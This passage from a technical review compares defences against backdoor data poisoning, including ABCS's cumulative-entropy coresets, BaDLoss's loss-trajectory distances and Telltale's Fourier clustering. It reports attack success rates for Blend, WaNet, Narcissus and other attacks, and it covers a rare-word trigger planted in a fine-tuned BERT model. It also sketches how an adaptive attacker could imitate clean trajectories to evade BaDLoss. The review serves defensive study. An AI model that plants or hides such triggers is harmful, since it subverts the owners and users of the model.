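where p is the list of class probabilities and e_y is a list with 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. The score runs from 0 to √2, or about 1.41. For the three invented samples in the opening section, it is 0.37 for the ordinary image, 1.33 for the mislabelled one and 0.01 for the triggered one, the same order as their training losses.

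EL2N closely resembles loss. With ten classes, it lies between 1.05 and 1.41 times (1 − p_y), where p_y is the probability of the given label. HARVEY's reverse cross-entropy is also a multiple of (1 − p_y). EL2N behaves like a loss with an upper bound, so one very wrong prediction can't dominate an average.

Paul and colleagues averaged both scores over ten training runs, because scores from a single network gave worse subsets. They dropped the half of CIFAR-10 with the lowest EL2N scores, computed a few epochs into training, and lost no accuracy. An earlier version of their paper also reported that GraNd works before any training, but that result came from a software bug and they withdrew it in the current version.

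### Six scores on one poisoned dataset

Zhao and Wressnegger poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10 with the Blend attack, using a Hello Kitty picture at an opacity of 0.1, and trained a ResNet-18. For each score, they kept the highest-scoring samples as a coreset, trained a new network on them, and measured its clean accuracy and attack success rate. They tried several coreset sizes and repeated each experiment five times.

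Coresets selected with any of the six scores trained a network to about the same clean accuracy as the full dataset. The three uncertainty scores also kept the share of poisoned samples below the original 5%, but the attack success rate varied widely between runs, and a coreset that was nearly clean in one run could contain many poisoned samples in the next. Results with the loss-based scores varied much less. Only EL2N came close to stopping the attack, with success rates between 2% and 6%, and its coresets still contained some poisoned samples.

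The instability arises because, late in training, the network is confident about almost every sample, so clean and poisoned samples have nearly the same uncertainty. A ranking from a single late epoch therefore depends heavily on small, random changes in the weights.

The six-score test does not compare loss with uncertainty on equal terms, because the uncertainty scores came from one epoch of one run, while each loss-based score combined many epochs or several random starts. The EL2N in this test also differs from the original. Paul and colleagues average it over runs at a fixed epoch, but Zhao and Wressnegger describe it as a sum over epochs and found the summing crucial to its success. So far, the evidence favours averaging scores but does little to show whether a score should use the label. The test did not include the plain cross-entropy loss that ABL uses to rank samples.

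### Summing entropy over epochs

The natural next step was to sum the uncertainty scores too. Most of the variation between runs disappeared, and summed entropy gave the lowest attack success rate and the highest clean accuracy at every coreset size. Zhao and Wressnegger call the result cumulative entropy, or CENT:

CENT(x) = (1/T) · [Ĥ₁(x) + Ĥ₂(x) + … + Ĥ_T(x)]

Ĥ_t(x) = (H_t(x) − smallest H_t) / (largest H_t − smallest H_t)

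H_t(x) is the predictive entropy of the sample after epoch t, and the smallest and largest values are taken over the whole training set in that epoch. Rescaling puts each epoch's entropies between 0 and 1. Without it, the early epochs would count for more, because a half-trained network is uncertain about nearly every sample. Rescaling improved accuracy slightly and removed more of the poisoned samples, especially under WaNet.

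To show what the sum adds, the table gives invented rescaled entropies for two samples over five epochs. The clean sample is a blurred photograph of a bird, and the triggered sample is a dog with a patch, labelled "cat".

| Sample | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | CENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Triggered | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

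In epoch 4, the network is fairly sure of the bird and a little unsure of the dog, so a defender who ranked the samples then would prefer the triggered one. Over five epochs, the clean sample ranks far ahead despite that one bad epoch.

Averaging over 40 epochs shrinks the noise by less than the factor of about six expected if errors in different epochs were independent, because the weights change only gradually. Averaging also can't correct an error that persists. If a network takes 20 epochs to learn a trigger, the triggered samples may look uncertain for all 20.

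WaNet is one of these slower attacks, and it gives a better comparison of the two families because both scores now cover many epochs. EL2N left enough poison in the coreset for a high attack success rate. Cumulative entropy greatly weakened the attack when the coreset was 40% of the data, but the success rate was still relatively high at 50%.

The difference probably arises because EL2N uses the label and entropy does not. Before the network has learned the trigger, it may give a poisoned dog image labelled "cat" a probability of 0.95 for "dog". If "cat" gets 0.01 and the other eight classes share the rest, EL2N is 1.37, close to its maximum, so the sample goes to the top of the ranking and into the coreset. The entropy is only 0.31, out of a possible 2.30. Once the network has learned the trigger, it predicts "cat" with high probability, and the entropy is low again. Entropy is therefore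 high only while the prediction is shifting from "dog" to "cat", whereas EL2N stays high until the network learns the trigger. On this reasoning, a label-free score has an advantage against slow dirty-label attacks, though not for the reason Ying and Wu give.

### How ABCS selects its training data

ABCS uses cumulative entropy in a three-phase procedure. It begins with ten warm-up epochs of ordinary training on the whole poisoned dataset, which gives the network time to learn the trigger.

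ABCS also uses the warm-up to set the size of the coreset, which is the number of samples whose rescaled entropy is above the average for correctly classified samples. Under the Blend attack, the coreset was 54% of CIFAR-10, 33% of GTSRB and 82% of Tiny-ImageNet. When Zhao and Wressnegger included misclassified samples in the average, the threshold rose. On Tiny-ImageNet, the hardest dataset, the coreset shrank to 49% and clean accuracy fell from 61% to 39%.

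The selection phase lasts 40 epochs, each with three steps:

1. Train on the whole dataset for one epoch.
2. Unlearn the samples whose entropy is above the average for correctly classified samples.
3. Recompute the entropy of every sample, rescale it and add it to the running total.

The unlearning is unusual because it acts on the samples that are probably clean. It is meant to make the network's predictions for them even less certain, which widens the gap between them and the poisoned samples. ABL unlearns by raising the loss without limit. ABCS instead trains towards a smoothed label, which with ten classes has a probability of 0.19 for the given label and 0.09 for each of the others. The entropy of that target is 2.27, almost the maximum, but having a fixed target keeps the network from diverging. A reduced learning rate and a penalty on large weight changes add further protection.

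A poisoned sample that still looks uncertain at this stage would receive the same treatment and look even more like a clean one. This is presumably why the warm-up matters. A shorter warm-up let more poisoned samples into the coreset and raised the attack success rate. Under WaNet, the warm-up and the unlearning each reduced the share of poisoned samples.

After 40 epochs, ABCS takes the samples with the highest CENT scores, discards the network, and trains a new one from scratch on this coreset for 200 epochs, so the damage from unlearning does not carry over to the final model. Training on fewer samples helps offset the time spent on selection. In total, ABCS took 0.97 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 times as long on Tiny-ImageNet, while DBD took about 12 to 14 times as long on these datasets.

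### Results against eight attacks

The main experiment used CIFAR-10, ResNet-18, a poisoning rate of 5% and five random seeds. CBD is a defence that trains one model to learn the backdoor, then trains a second to be as independent of the first as possible. ISSBA is an attack that uses a different faint trigger for each image. The table gives average attack success rates (%), except in the last row.

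| Attack | ABL | DBD | CBD | V&B | HARVEY | ABCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.4 | 2.2 | 20.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Blend | 35.0 | 7.3 | 47.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| CL | 1.5 | 3.9 | 14.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Dynamic | 3.1 | 99.8 | 8.4 | 13.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| WaNet | 60.0 | 2.4 | 48.2 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| ISSBA | 1.0 | 10.9 | 83.1 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Low-frequency | 41.4 | 96.7 | 69.4 | 57.3 | 39.6 | 3.0 |
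| Adaptive-Blend | 62.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 | 96.0 | 75.4 | 5.7 |
| Mean | 25.58 | 28.66 | 43.94 | 21.48 | 15.32 | 1.84 |
| Mean clean accuracy | 88.6 | 92.5 | 90.4 | 93.9 | 93.7 | 94.4 |

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded at least 95% of the time, and average clean accuracy was also 94.4%. ABCS was the only defence that kept every attack's success rate below 10%.

ABCS's lead over HARVEY comes entirely from the last two attacks, low-frequency and Adaptive-Blend, which HARVEY can't reliably handle. On the other six, HARVEY averages 1.3% and ABCS 1.0%, a difference too small to matter when a model without any backdoor scores about as much. These results are consistent with the HARVEY paper, in which Zhao and Wressnegger reported a worst attack success rate below 2% on six attacks that didn't include low-frequency or Adaptive-Blend.

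These defences also vary widely between runs, which the averages don't show. HARVEY's average of 39.6% on the low-frequency attack has a standard deviation of 51 points over five runs, which is close to the largest possible. It must have stopped the attack almost completely in three runs and hardly at all in the other two. ABL's results on WaNet and the low-frequency attack follow the same pattern. A defender usually trains the final model once, so an average of 40% here means roughly a two-in-five chance of a fully working backdoor. For ABCS, the largest standard deviation was 1.6 points.

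Adaptive-Blend was also the hardest attack for ABCS on GTSRB, with a success rate of 7.9%, while no other attack exceeded 2%. HARVEY failed almost completely against both difficult attacks on GTSRB. ABL's weakness against Adaptive-Blend on CIFAR-10 evidently didn't carry over to GTSRB, as the attack's success rate fell from 62% to 0.2%.

Zhao and Wressnegger ran ASD separately because it starts from 100 trusted images. On the same eight attacks, it averaged an 8.8% attack success rate and 93.2% clean accuracy. Its average attack success rate was better than HARVEY's, again because of the last two attacks, which succeeded 5.7% and 34.8% of the time against ASD. HARVEY did better on Blend and WaNet. The trusted images seem to help against triggers that are hard to recognise, but they don't stop these attacks completely.

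On unpoisoned data, ABCS was about as accurate as ordinary training, scoring 94.8% on CIFAR-10, 98.1% on GTSRB and 61.2% on Tiny-ImageNet, against 94.6%, 98.4% and 62.2%. HARVEY lost at most 1.4 points on any of the three datasets, while ABL lost 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 25 on Tiny-ImageNet.

### What the coreset keeps and what it throws away

The CIFAR-10 coresets contained about 55% of the training set. For BadNets, Blend, CL and ISSBA, the share of poisoned samples in them was 0.00% to two decimal places. The other coresets were slightly less clean:

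| Attack | Coreset (% of training set) | Poison in coreset (%) | Approximate number of poisoned samples | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | 54.9 | 0.01 | 3 | 1.2 |
| WaNet | 57.8 | 0.20 | 58 | 0.9 |
| Low-frequency | 54.9 | 0.19 | 52 | 3.0 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 56.0 | 0.54 | 151 | 5.7 |

ABCS kept about 6% of the 2,500 Adaptive-Blend samples, or about 150, which was enough to leave a weak backdoor. WaNet and the low-frequency attack left about the same number of poisoned samples, but only the low-frequency attack had a noticeable effect, so the outcome doesn't depend only on how much poison remains.

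At a poisoning rate of 1%, a few more poisoned samples tended to get into the coreset, but the attack success rate stayed below 5%.

However, ABCS would make a poor detector, because most of the samples it rejects are ordinary, easy photographs. It rejects about 22,700 of the 50,000 samples, and at most 2,500 of the rejected samples (about 11%) are poisoned.

Like ASD in its middle stage, ABCS sets no quota for each class, which helps to keep poisoned samples out. The coreset contains fewer images from easy classes and more from difficult ones, such as cats. Even so, the accuracy for each class was similar to that of a network trained on the full clean dataset.

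### Text classifiers and attackers who know the defence

In an appendix, Zhao and Wressnegger applied ABCS to BERT, a pretrained language model they fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. The trigger was a rare word inserted into 5% of the training texts. They shortened the warm-up to five epochs and the selection to ten, because a pretrained model learns faster. ABCS removed most of the poison, but accuracy fell slightly on the five-class version of the task.

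The paper also compares ABCS with SEEP, a defence designed for text, using SEEP's published figures because its code isn't available. With two sentiment classes and a rare-word trigger, the attack success rate was 4.9% for ABCS and 7.4% for SEEP. When the trigger was a sentence structure, the rate was 12.7% for ABCS and 10.0% for SEEP. These differences are hard to interpret because a two-class model with 92% accuracy makes about 8% errors anyway, and every error on a text from the class the attacker isn't targeting counts as a successful attack. The experiment does show that ABCS can work on text, but only for classification with a handful of labels.

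Another appendix covers attackers who know how ABCS selects data and try to make their poisoned samples look informative. ABCS generally still reduced the attack success rate substantially, though often not as far as in the main experiment, and in the worst cases a clearly usable backdoor remained. These attacks often produced a weaker backdoor even without a defence, because samples that are harder to recognise are usually also harder to learn from. Zhao and Wressnegger designed the tests themselves, so attackers with more time and a stronger motive might do better, and the paper offers no theoretical guarantee against this.

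### Why the papers disagree about ABL

DLP is missing from the comparison, so there is no direct test of the two entropy-based defences. A reader might hope to compare them through ABL, which both papers include, but the papers don't agree on how well ABL works. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rates after ABL, and the accuracy it cost on unpoisoned data, were:

| Experiments by | Network | Poisoning rate | BadNets (%) | Blend (%) | CL (%) | Accuracy lost (points) |
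|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | WideResNet-16-1 | 10% | 3.0 | 16.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| Ying and Wu | WideResNet-16-1 | 10% | 4.1 | 16.4 | 0.0 | 4.9 |
| Zhao and Wressnegger | ResNet-18 | 5% | 0.4 | 35.0 | 1.5 | 11.2 |

Ying and Wu used the same network and poisoning rate as Li and colleagues and got nearly the same attack success rates. Zhao and Wressnegger used a different network and poisoning rate. They also describe five epochs of unlearning, whereas ABL's original schedule has 20. Less unlearning could explain why Blend survived more often, but not why clean accuracy fell further.

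Chance may account for much of the remaining gap. The 35.0% for Blend has a standard deviation of 38 points, so a single run at 16% would not be surprising. Ying and Wu report one figure for each attack, with no measure of spread.

ANP, the pruning defence, also appears in both papers, but it doesn't help to compare their results either. The attack success rate on Blend with ANP was 0.5% in Ying and Wu's experiments and 4.4% in Zhao and Wressnegger's. ABCS's larger margin over ABL on Blend, 34 points compared with DLP's 16, doesn't show that ABCS is the better defence.

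The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to comparisons within the eight-attack table. Zhao and Wressnegger ran the other defences mostly with default settings, but developed ABCS on CIFAR-10 while checking its results on Blend and WaNet, two of the eight attacks in the final comparison. HARVEY is their own earlier work, so they had good reason to run it properly, and their report that it fails against two attacks is credible. But the evidence that ABCS succeeds where HARVEY fails comes from one team. An independent replication, preferably including DLP, would be more informative than testing another attack.

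### Ambiguous images and wrong labels

ABCS keeps the samples the network is least certain about, which in a real dataset include many ambiguous images. Keeping these can be useful, because difficult samples are often the most valuable for training, but it depends on how many mislabelled samples are kept with them.

A clear image with a wrong label has low entropy at first, so ABCS should mostly leave it out of the coreset. Later, as the network memorises the wrong label, probability shifts from the true class to the given one, and entropy rises during the shift. Cumulative entropy over 40 epochs can capture this rise, which a measurement at a single epoch might miss. If a mislabelled image is blurred, the network is uncertain about it from the start. Zhao and Wressnegger cite research in which random labels raised a network's uncertainty, so ABCS probably selects a disproportionate number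 of mislabelled samples.

The size of the coreset limits how far the share of wrong labels can rise. If 3% of a dataset's labels are wrong and all of those samples enter a coreset containing 55% of the data, the share rises to 5.5%. With a coreset of 33%, as on GTSRB, it could reach 9%. These are worst cases, and a network can tolerate a few per cent of random errors, but errors that follow a pattern would be more harmful.

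EL2N has this weakness more severely, because a sample gets almost the highest possible score when the model confidently disagrees with its label. When Paul and colleagues looked for the best 40% of CIFAR-10 to train on, they got better results by leaving out about 500 of the highest-scoring samples. After they randomised 10% of the labels, the best selection left out more. The highest-scoring samples included mislabelled images, but also images with odd angles, unusual backgrounds or untypical members of a class.

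A defender could treat cumulative entropy in the same way and drop the extreme top of the ranking as well as the bottom. Choosing the upper cut-off requires a validation set with trusted labels, which ABCS doesn't otherwise need. Zhao and Wressnegger didn't test ABCS on data with many ordinary labelling errors.

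## Whole loss curves and several attacks at once: BaDLoss

ABL works only if a network learns the backdoor faster than the real task. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes two opposing views on whether it does. Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) hold that triggers are the strongest features in a poisoned dataset, so a network learns them easily. Hayase and colleagues (2021) treat poisoned samples as anomalies that conflict with natural features and are therefore harder to learn.

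Alex and colleagues compared the average losses of poisoned and clean samples under seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The poisoned samples' loss fell faster than the clean samples' under some attacks and more slowly under others. Under Narcissus, a clean-label attack that adds an optimised pattern to very few images, the poisoned samples had a higher loss than the clean ones until about epoch 10 and a lower loss after that.

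Learning speed also depends on the poisoning rate. With random noise blended into the images, the network learned the poisoned samples more slowly than clean ones at low rates and more quickly at high rates. In the Narcissus attack, 25 of the 50,000 images were poisoned. That is about one poisoned image in every 16 batches of 128, compared with about 13 per batch in Li and colleagues' main experiments.

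The same attack can also produce different curves in different experiments, so a defender can't assume that an attack has one characteristic curve. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) also poisoned 0.05% of CIFAR-10 with Narcissus, but found that the poisoned samples' loss was always higher than the clean samples'. They trained a ResNet-18 with batches of four images, while Alex and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with batches of 128. Either difference could have affected the curves.

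Gao, Peng and colleagues also found high losses with partial backdoors, which respond to the trigger only in images from one chosen class. To create one, the attacker also adds the trigger to images from other classes but leaves their labels correct. As in an all-to-all attack, the trigger alone therefore does not predict the label.

### Comparing curves with known samples

A loss trajectory is the list of a sample's training losses over successive epochs. Averaging it discards the order, so a loss that starts high and ends low can look the same as one that stays in the middle. The variability score in dataset cartography also ignores the order.

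*Learning from Training Dynamics* (2022) found that mislabelled samples had a lower average probability for the given label than correctly labelled ones, and a higher variance, especially in the second half of training. These differences alone were not enough to identify the mislabelled samples precisely, so the method uses a classifier trained on the whole list of probabilities. Swayamdipta and colleagues instead expected mislabelled samples to have low variability. Training of their pretrained language model may have ended before it memorised many of the wrong labels.

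A trajectory can also be useful without exact values. *Learning Discriminative Dynamics with Label Corruption for Noisy Label Detection* (2024) records +1 in each epoch when no other class has a higher logit than the given label, and −1 otherwise. The list −1, −1, −1, +1, +1 means that the given label first had the top logit in the fourth epoch. This score keeps the timing that AUM averages away, but discards the size of the margin, which AUM keeps.

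Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in *Metadata Archaeology*, turned such comparisons into a general method. They start with probes, which are small groups of samples known to be of a certain type, such as typical, atypical, corrupted or mislabelled. According to a summary by dblalock (2022), they make the mislabelled probes by changing labels at random. They train the network on the probes together with the rest of the data, then give every other sample the type of the probes whose loss trajectories are most like its own.

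The probes replace a fixed loss threshold, which would need adjusting for each dataset and network. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the method did about as well as far more complicated methods at several tasks, including finding and correcting wrong labels. However, randomly changed labels may not resemble the mistakes people make when labelling.

This scheme is harder to apply to backdoors because a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make probes for it. Alex and colleagues therefore propose BaDLoss, a defence that uses only clean probes and treats any training example whose loss curve is far from theirs as suspect. Siddiqui and David Krueger worked on both methods.

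### Distance from clean trajectories

BaDLoss, short for Backdoor Detection via Loss Dynamics, has five steps:

1. Include 250 samples known to be clean in the training set.
2. Train a network for 30% of the planned number of epochs, and record every sample's loss after each epoch. On CIFAR-10 this takes 30 epochs.
3. For each remaining sample, find the 50 clean trajectories closest to its own and compute an anomaly score from the distances.
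4. Remove the 40% of samples with the highest scores.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

If ℓ_t is a sample's loss after epoch t, its trajectory is s = (ℓ₁, ℓ₂, …, ℓ_T). The anomaly score is

score(s) = Σ ln(‖s − g‖ + ε)

The sum runs over the 50 nearest clean trajectories g, and ‖s − g‖ is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two lists. The constant ε is 10⁻⁸ and serves only to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Alex and colleagues write the score as proportional to the probability of a backdoor, but the score can be negative. BaDLoss uses it only to rank samples.

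The removal share is 40% in both the final paper and the 2024 preprint by Alex and colleagues. The preprint's formula adds up the distances without taking logarithms, which can change the ranking. Suppose BaDLoss used two neighbours, at distances of 1 and 9 from one sample and 4 and 4 from another. The sums are 10 and 8, so the first sample looks more suspicious. With logarithms, being close to even one clean trajectory counts for more, so the scores are 2.20 and 2.77 and the second sample looks more suspicious. Both versions report the same average attack success rates for BaDLoss on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, so perhaps only the written formula changed.

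The invented trajectories below cover four epochs and use a single clean reference.

| Sample | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Average loss | Distance from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reference | 1.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Another clean sample | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.35 |
| Trigger learned early | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1.59 |
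| Loss high, then low | 2.30 | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Mislabelled | 4.00 | 4.50 | 4.20 | 3.00 | 3.93 | 6.17 |

The fourth sample has the same average loss as the reference, so comparing averages would miss it, but its trajectory is twice as far from the reference as the other clean sample's. A filter for low losses in epoch 2 would catch only the trigger learned early.

The example also shows a weakness of measuring distance on raw losses. A loss can't fall below zero, so a sample learned very early can be only a limited distance below the clean trajectories, while a sample with a high loss can be any distance above them. BaDLoss looks for deviations in both directions, but high losses can produce much larger scores.

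### Seven attacks in one dataset

Most experiments poison a dataset with only one attack. A dataset collected from the web could contain several, from different attackers or from one attacker who wants a better chance of success. Alex and colleagues put seven attacks into CIFAR-10, six into GTSRB and five into Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 9,500 training images. They poisoned between 8% and 10% of each dataset and put no more than one trigger in any image.

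The network learned most of the attacks at once, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Some attacks made others more or less effective. On GTSRB, a single-pixel trigger succeeded 1% of the time alone and 93% of the time alongside the other attacks, perhaps because learning a larger patch in the corner gave the network features that also respond to the pixel. On CIFAR-10, the same trigger's success rate fell from 67% to 35%.

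Several older defences assume there is only one attack. Neural Cleanse reconstructs a possible trigger for each class and looks for a class whose trigger is unusually small. If many classes are under attack, none stands out. On GTSRB, the average attack success rate with Neural Cleanse was 9.7% for single attacks and 89.2% when all six were used together. Activation clustering relies on the samples in an attacked class forming two groups, which may not happen when two attacks share a target. With ABL, samples from the most easily learned attack may fill the bottom of the loss ranking, leaving the other attacks undetected.

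The attack success rates (%) with all seven attacks in CIFAR-10 were:

| Attack | No defence | ABL's loss filter | Spectral Signatures | CBD | BaDLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 91.6 | 94.0 | 91.5 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| Single pixel | 35.0 | 71.3 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Blend, random noise | 99.3 | 99.1 | 3.3 | 15.8 | 6.2 |
| Blend, dimple pattern | 96.7 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 6.5 | 4.3 |
| SIG | 45.4 | 62.9 | 31.5 | 40.1 | 33.5 |
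| Narcissus | 99.9 | 5.0 | 94.7 | 31.8 | 7.8 |
| Frequency | 100.0 | 14.9 | 0.2 | 5.7 | 1.4 |
| Mean | 81.12 | 63.87 | 46.36 | 15.06 | 7.98 |
| Clean accuracy | 91.8 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 70.8 | 88.4 |

BaDLoss had the lowest average. CBD came second, but it lowered clean accuracy by 21 points, which would make the model much less useful.

The ABL column shows results for a modified version of the defence. Alex and colleagues found ABL's unlearning step unstable, so they instead deleted the 15% of samples with the lowest loss and retrained the network. The patch attack still succeeded on more than 90% of triggered images, even when it was the only attack in the dataset. The original ABL held a similar attack to a 3% success rate at the same poisoning rate of 1%, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well ABL works with its unlearning step.

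Alex and colleagues also compare BaDLoss with the average of eight other defences:

| Dataset | No defence (%) | Mean of eight other defences (%) | BaDLoss (%) | Clean accuracy without defence (%) | Clean accuracy with BaDLoss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.12 | 63.44 | 7.98 | 91.8 | 88.4 |
| GTSRB | 89.24 | 74.83 | 10.29 | 97.1 | 94.8 |
| Imagenette | 72.81 | 41.74 | 19.17 | 90.9 | 85.6 |

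A defender would choose the best alternative rather than the average one. On Imagenette, that is Cognitive Distillation, which searches each image for the smallest part that produces the same network output. Its attack success rate was 24.7% and its clean accuracy was 88.1%. BaDLoss's attack success rate was 5.5 points lower, but its clean accuracy was also 2.5 points lower. On GTSRB, CBD's attack success rate of 9.7% was slightly lower than BaDLoss's, but CBD's accuracy was only 72%. BaDLoss's advantage is clearest on CIFAR-10, the dataset that Alex and colleagues used to choose its settings.

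BaDLoss did little against the clean-label attack SIG. It lowered SIG's success rate only from 57% to 53% on Imagenette, and made no difference on CIFAR-10 when SIG was the only attack. BaDLoss did stop Narcissus, which also leaves labels unchanged, so clean labels alone don't explain the failure.

BaDLoss was also less effective on GTSRB against single attacks than against six at once. Single attacks had an average success rate of 32.7% against BaDLoss and 9.7% against Neural Cleanse, which also preserved more clean accuracy. Alex and colleagues describe BaDLoss's performance there as comparable with other defences, but based on these averages, a defender who expected only one attack would probably have done better with Neural Cleanse.

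BaDLoss was still useful on ImageNet-1k, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. It lowered the average success rate of five simultaneous attacks from 88.57% to 15.61%, and clean accuracy from 58.0% to 54.5%. The success rates of three attacks fell below 3%, while random-noise Blend remained at 29.5% and SIG at 46%. The total poisoning rate was only 0.28% of the dataset, but the patch attack used about 1,200 images, roughly as many as an average class contains.

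### The clean data that BaDLoss removes

With 8% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, removing 40% of the dataset means that at least 16,000 of the 20,000 deleted samples are clean. Alex and colleagues chose this share after testing others on CIFAR-10:

| Share removed (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | Mean attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.6 | 82.2 |
| 10 | 91.3 | 82.2 |
| 20 | 91.0 | 60.2 |
| 30 | 89.9 | 33.3 |
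| 40 | 88.4 | 11.4 |
| 50 | 85.8 | 6.4 |

Removing 10% had no effect on the average, although with a perfect ranking it should have been enough to delete all the poison. Most of the strangest trajectories evidently belong to clean samples, so BaDLoss, like ASD and ABCS, works better as a defence than as a detector.

The order in which the attacks disappeared fits the argument about distance. In the seven-attack dataset, the average loss of the single-pixel samples stayed above that of the clean ones, and this attack's success rate was already down to 2.6% when BaDLoss removed 20% of the data. The patch samples followed the clean trajectories fairly closely, and the patch still worked on 41% of triggered images when BaDLoss removed 30%.

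The test of removal shares also suggests how much results can vary. At a removal share of 40%, the average attack success rate is 11.35%, compared with 7.98% in the main results for the same settings. Almost all of the difference comes from random-noise Blend, which succeeded 29.7% of the time in the removal test and 6.2% in the main results. Alex and colleagues don't explain the difference, though they say that results for one architecture can vary widely. With a ResNet-34, random-noise Blend succeeded 77.5% of the time despite BaDLoss.

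BaDLoss also deletes a larger share of the clean samples in rare classes. In GTSRB, where some traffic signs are much more common than others, it removed 95.1% of the poisoned samples, along with 25.5% of the clean samples in the most common tenth of classes and 52.5% in the rarest tenth. The rarest classes had an average of 140 images each, so about 67 per class would remain. Alex and colleagues suggest choosing the known clean samples so that every class has some, but they didn't test this.

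The extra computation is less of a problem. Recording the losses requires an additional pass through the data after each epoch of the first training run, but the final network trains on only 60% of the samples. If such a pass takes a third as much computation as a training epoch, as Alex and colleagues estimate, the total on CIFAR-10 is about the same as for ordinary training.

An attacker who knows about BaDLoss could try to imitate the clean trajectories. Alex and colleagues argue that this would take too much computation, because optimising a trigger for it requires many training runs. But they report that networks learn random-noise Blend slowly at low poisoning rates and quickly at high ones. At some rate in between, its average trajectory may come close to that of clean data, and an attacker could look for that rate with a few trial runs on a similar network. Alex and colleagues acknowledge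 this weakness but did not test an adaptive attack.

### Trajectory spectra without clean samples

Gao, Peng and colleagues propose Telltale, a method that needs no clean reference set. They designed it for companies that collect data from many contributors and sell it, so it has to clean a dataset once, before buyers train on it.

Telltale trains a network normally, records the loss trajectories, and discards the part before convergence, the point where the loss on validation data stops changing much. For a BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, it kept only epochs 93 to 120. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct data, then shortens what remains of each trajectory to reduce noise.

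The next step is a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of n numbers z₀, …, z_(n−1) as a sum of waves:

Z_k = Σ z_t · e^(−2πikt/n)

The sum runs over t from 0 to n − 1. The size of Z_k is the wave's amplitude, and its angle is the wave's phase, or position along the list. Telltale passes both to DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups densely packed points and treats isolated ones as outliers. DBSCAN doesn't need the number of groups in advance, so it can put all the samples of a clean dataset in one group.

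The table gives Telltale's results on CIFAR-10. The precision column is calculated from the reported rates.

| Attack | Poisoned samples | Poisoned samples found (%) | Clean samples flagged (%) | Approximate precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 500 | 99.90 | 0.17 | 86 |
| Blend | 500 | 99.75 | 0.14 | 88 |
| WaNet | 2,500 | 97.32 | 0.22 | 96 |
| Narcissus | 25 | 96.00 | 0.61 | 7 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 150 | 95.33 | 1.97 | 13 |
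| None | 0 | – | 1.24 | – |

Telltale is much more selective than BaDLoss. Even against the Narcissus attack, where most of the flagged samples were clean, it flagged only about 330, few enough for a person to look through. It also worked on sound, text and estimating age from photographs, since all of these tasks have a training loss.

Gao, Peng and colleagues compared Telltale with ASSET and CT, two detectors that need clean samples. Against the Narcissus attack, ASSET found 91% of the poisoned samples and CT found 12%. On unpoisoned data, ASSET wrongly flagged 37% of samples, CT 6.6% and Telltale 1.24%.

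Gao, Peng and colleagues did not test BaDLoss or many different attacks at once. They measured detection but did not report how often the attacks succeeded after retraining. Telltale missed 67 WaNet samples. The network did not assign 40 of these to the attacker's class, which they take as a sign that those samples are harmless. It did assign the other 27 to that class, and these might preserve a backdoor.

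The Fourier transform helps, but the reason is less clear. The transform alone multiplies every distance between two lists by the same factor, √n, so it can't separate two overlapping groups. Any real improvement must come from treating amplitude and phase as separate measurements. Telltale applies the transform to the autoencoder's output, whose numbers needn't follow the order of the epochs, so the waves don't simply describe how quickly a sample's loss rises and falls.

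In an experiment without the transform, the share of clean samples flagged rose to 40%. DBSCAN uses a fixed radius to decide which points are neighbours, and leaving out the transform changes all the distances. If Gao, Peng and colleagues kept the same radius, some of the increase may have come from an unsuitable radius rather than the missing transform.

BaDLoss records losses over the first 30% of the planned epochs, when the network does most of its learning, whereas Telltale gets better results after discarding the early epochs. On BadNets, keeping those epochs lowered the share of poisoned samples Telltale found from 99.9% to 90.2% and raised the share of clean samples it flagged from 0.17% to 2.13%. It isn't known whether BaDLoss would also improve with later epochs, or whether Telltale would still work with seven attacks in the data.

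### Wrong labels and backdoors in the same data

Neither Alex and colleagues nor Gao, Peng and colleagues added ordinary labelling errors to their poisoned datasets. A real dataset could easily contain both poisoned samples and labelling errors, and the errors might interfere with the search for backdoors.

The main risk for BaDLoss is that mislabelled samples take the place of poisoned ones in the 40% of the training data it removes. Their losses stay high for a long time, so their trajectories are far from the clean ones. If 10% of CIFAR-10 had wrong labels, those samples could make up 5,000 of the 20,000 removed. If 40% had wrong labels, a noise rate common in tests of label filters, they could make up all 20,000, and triggers that the network learns quickly would stay in the data. A defender could remove more samples, but removing 40% already lowers accuracy.

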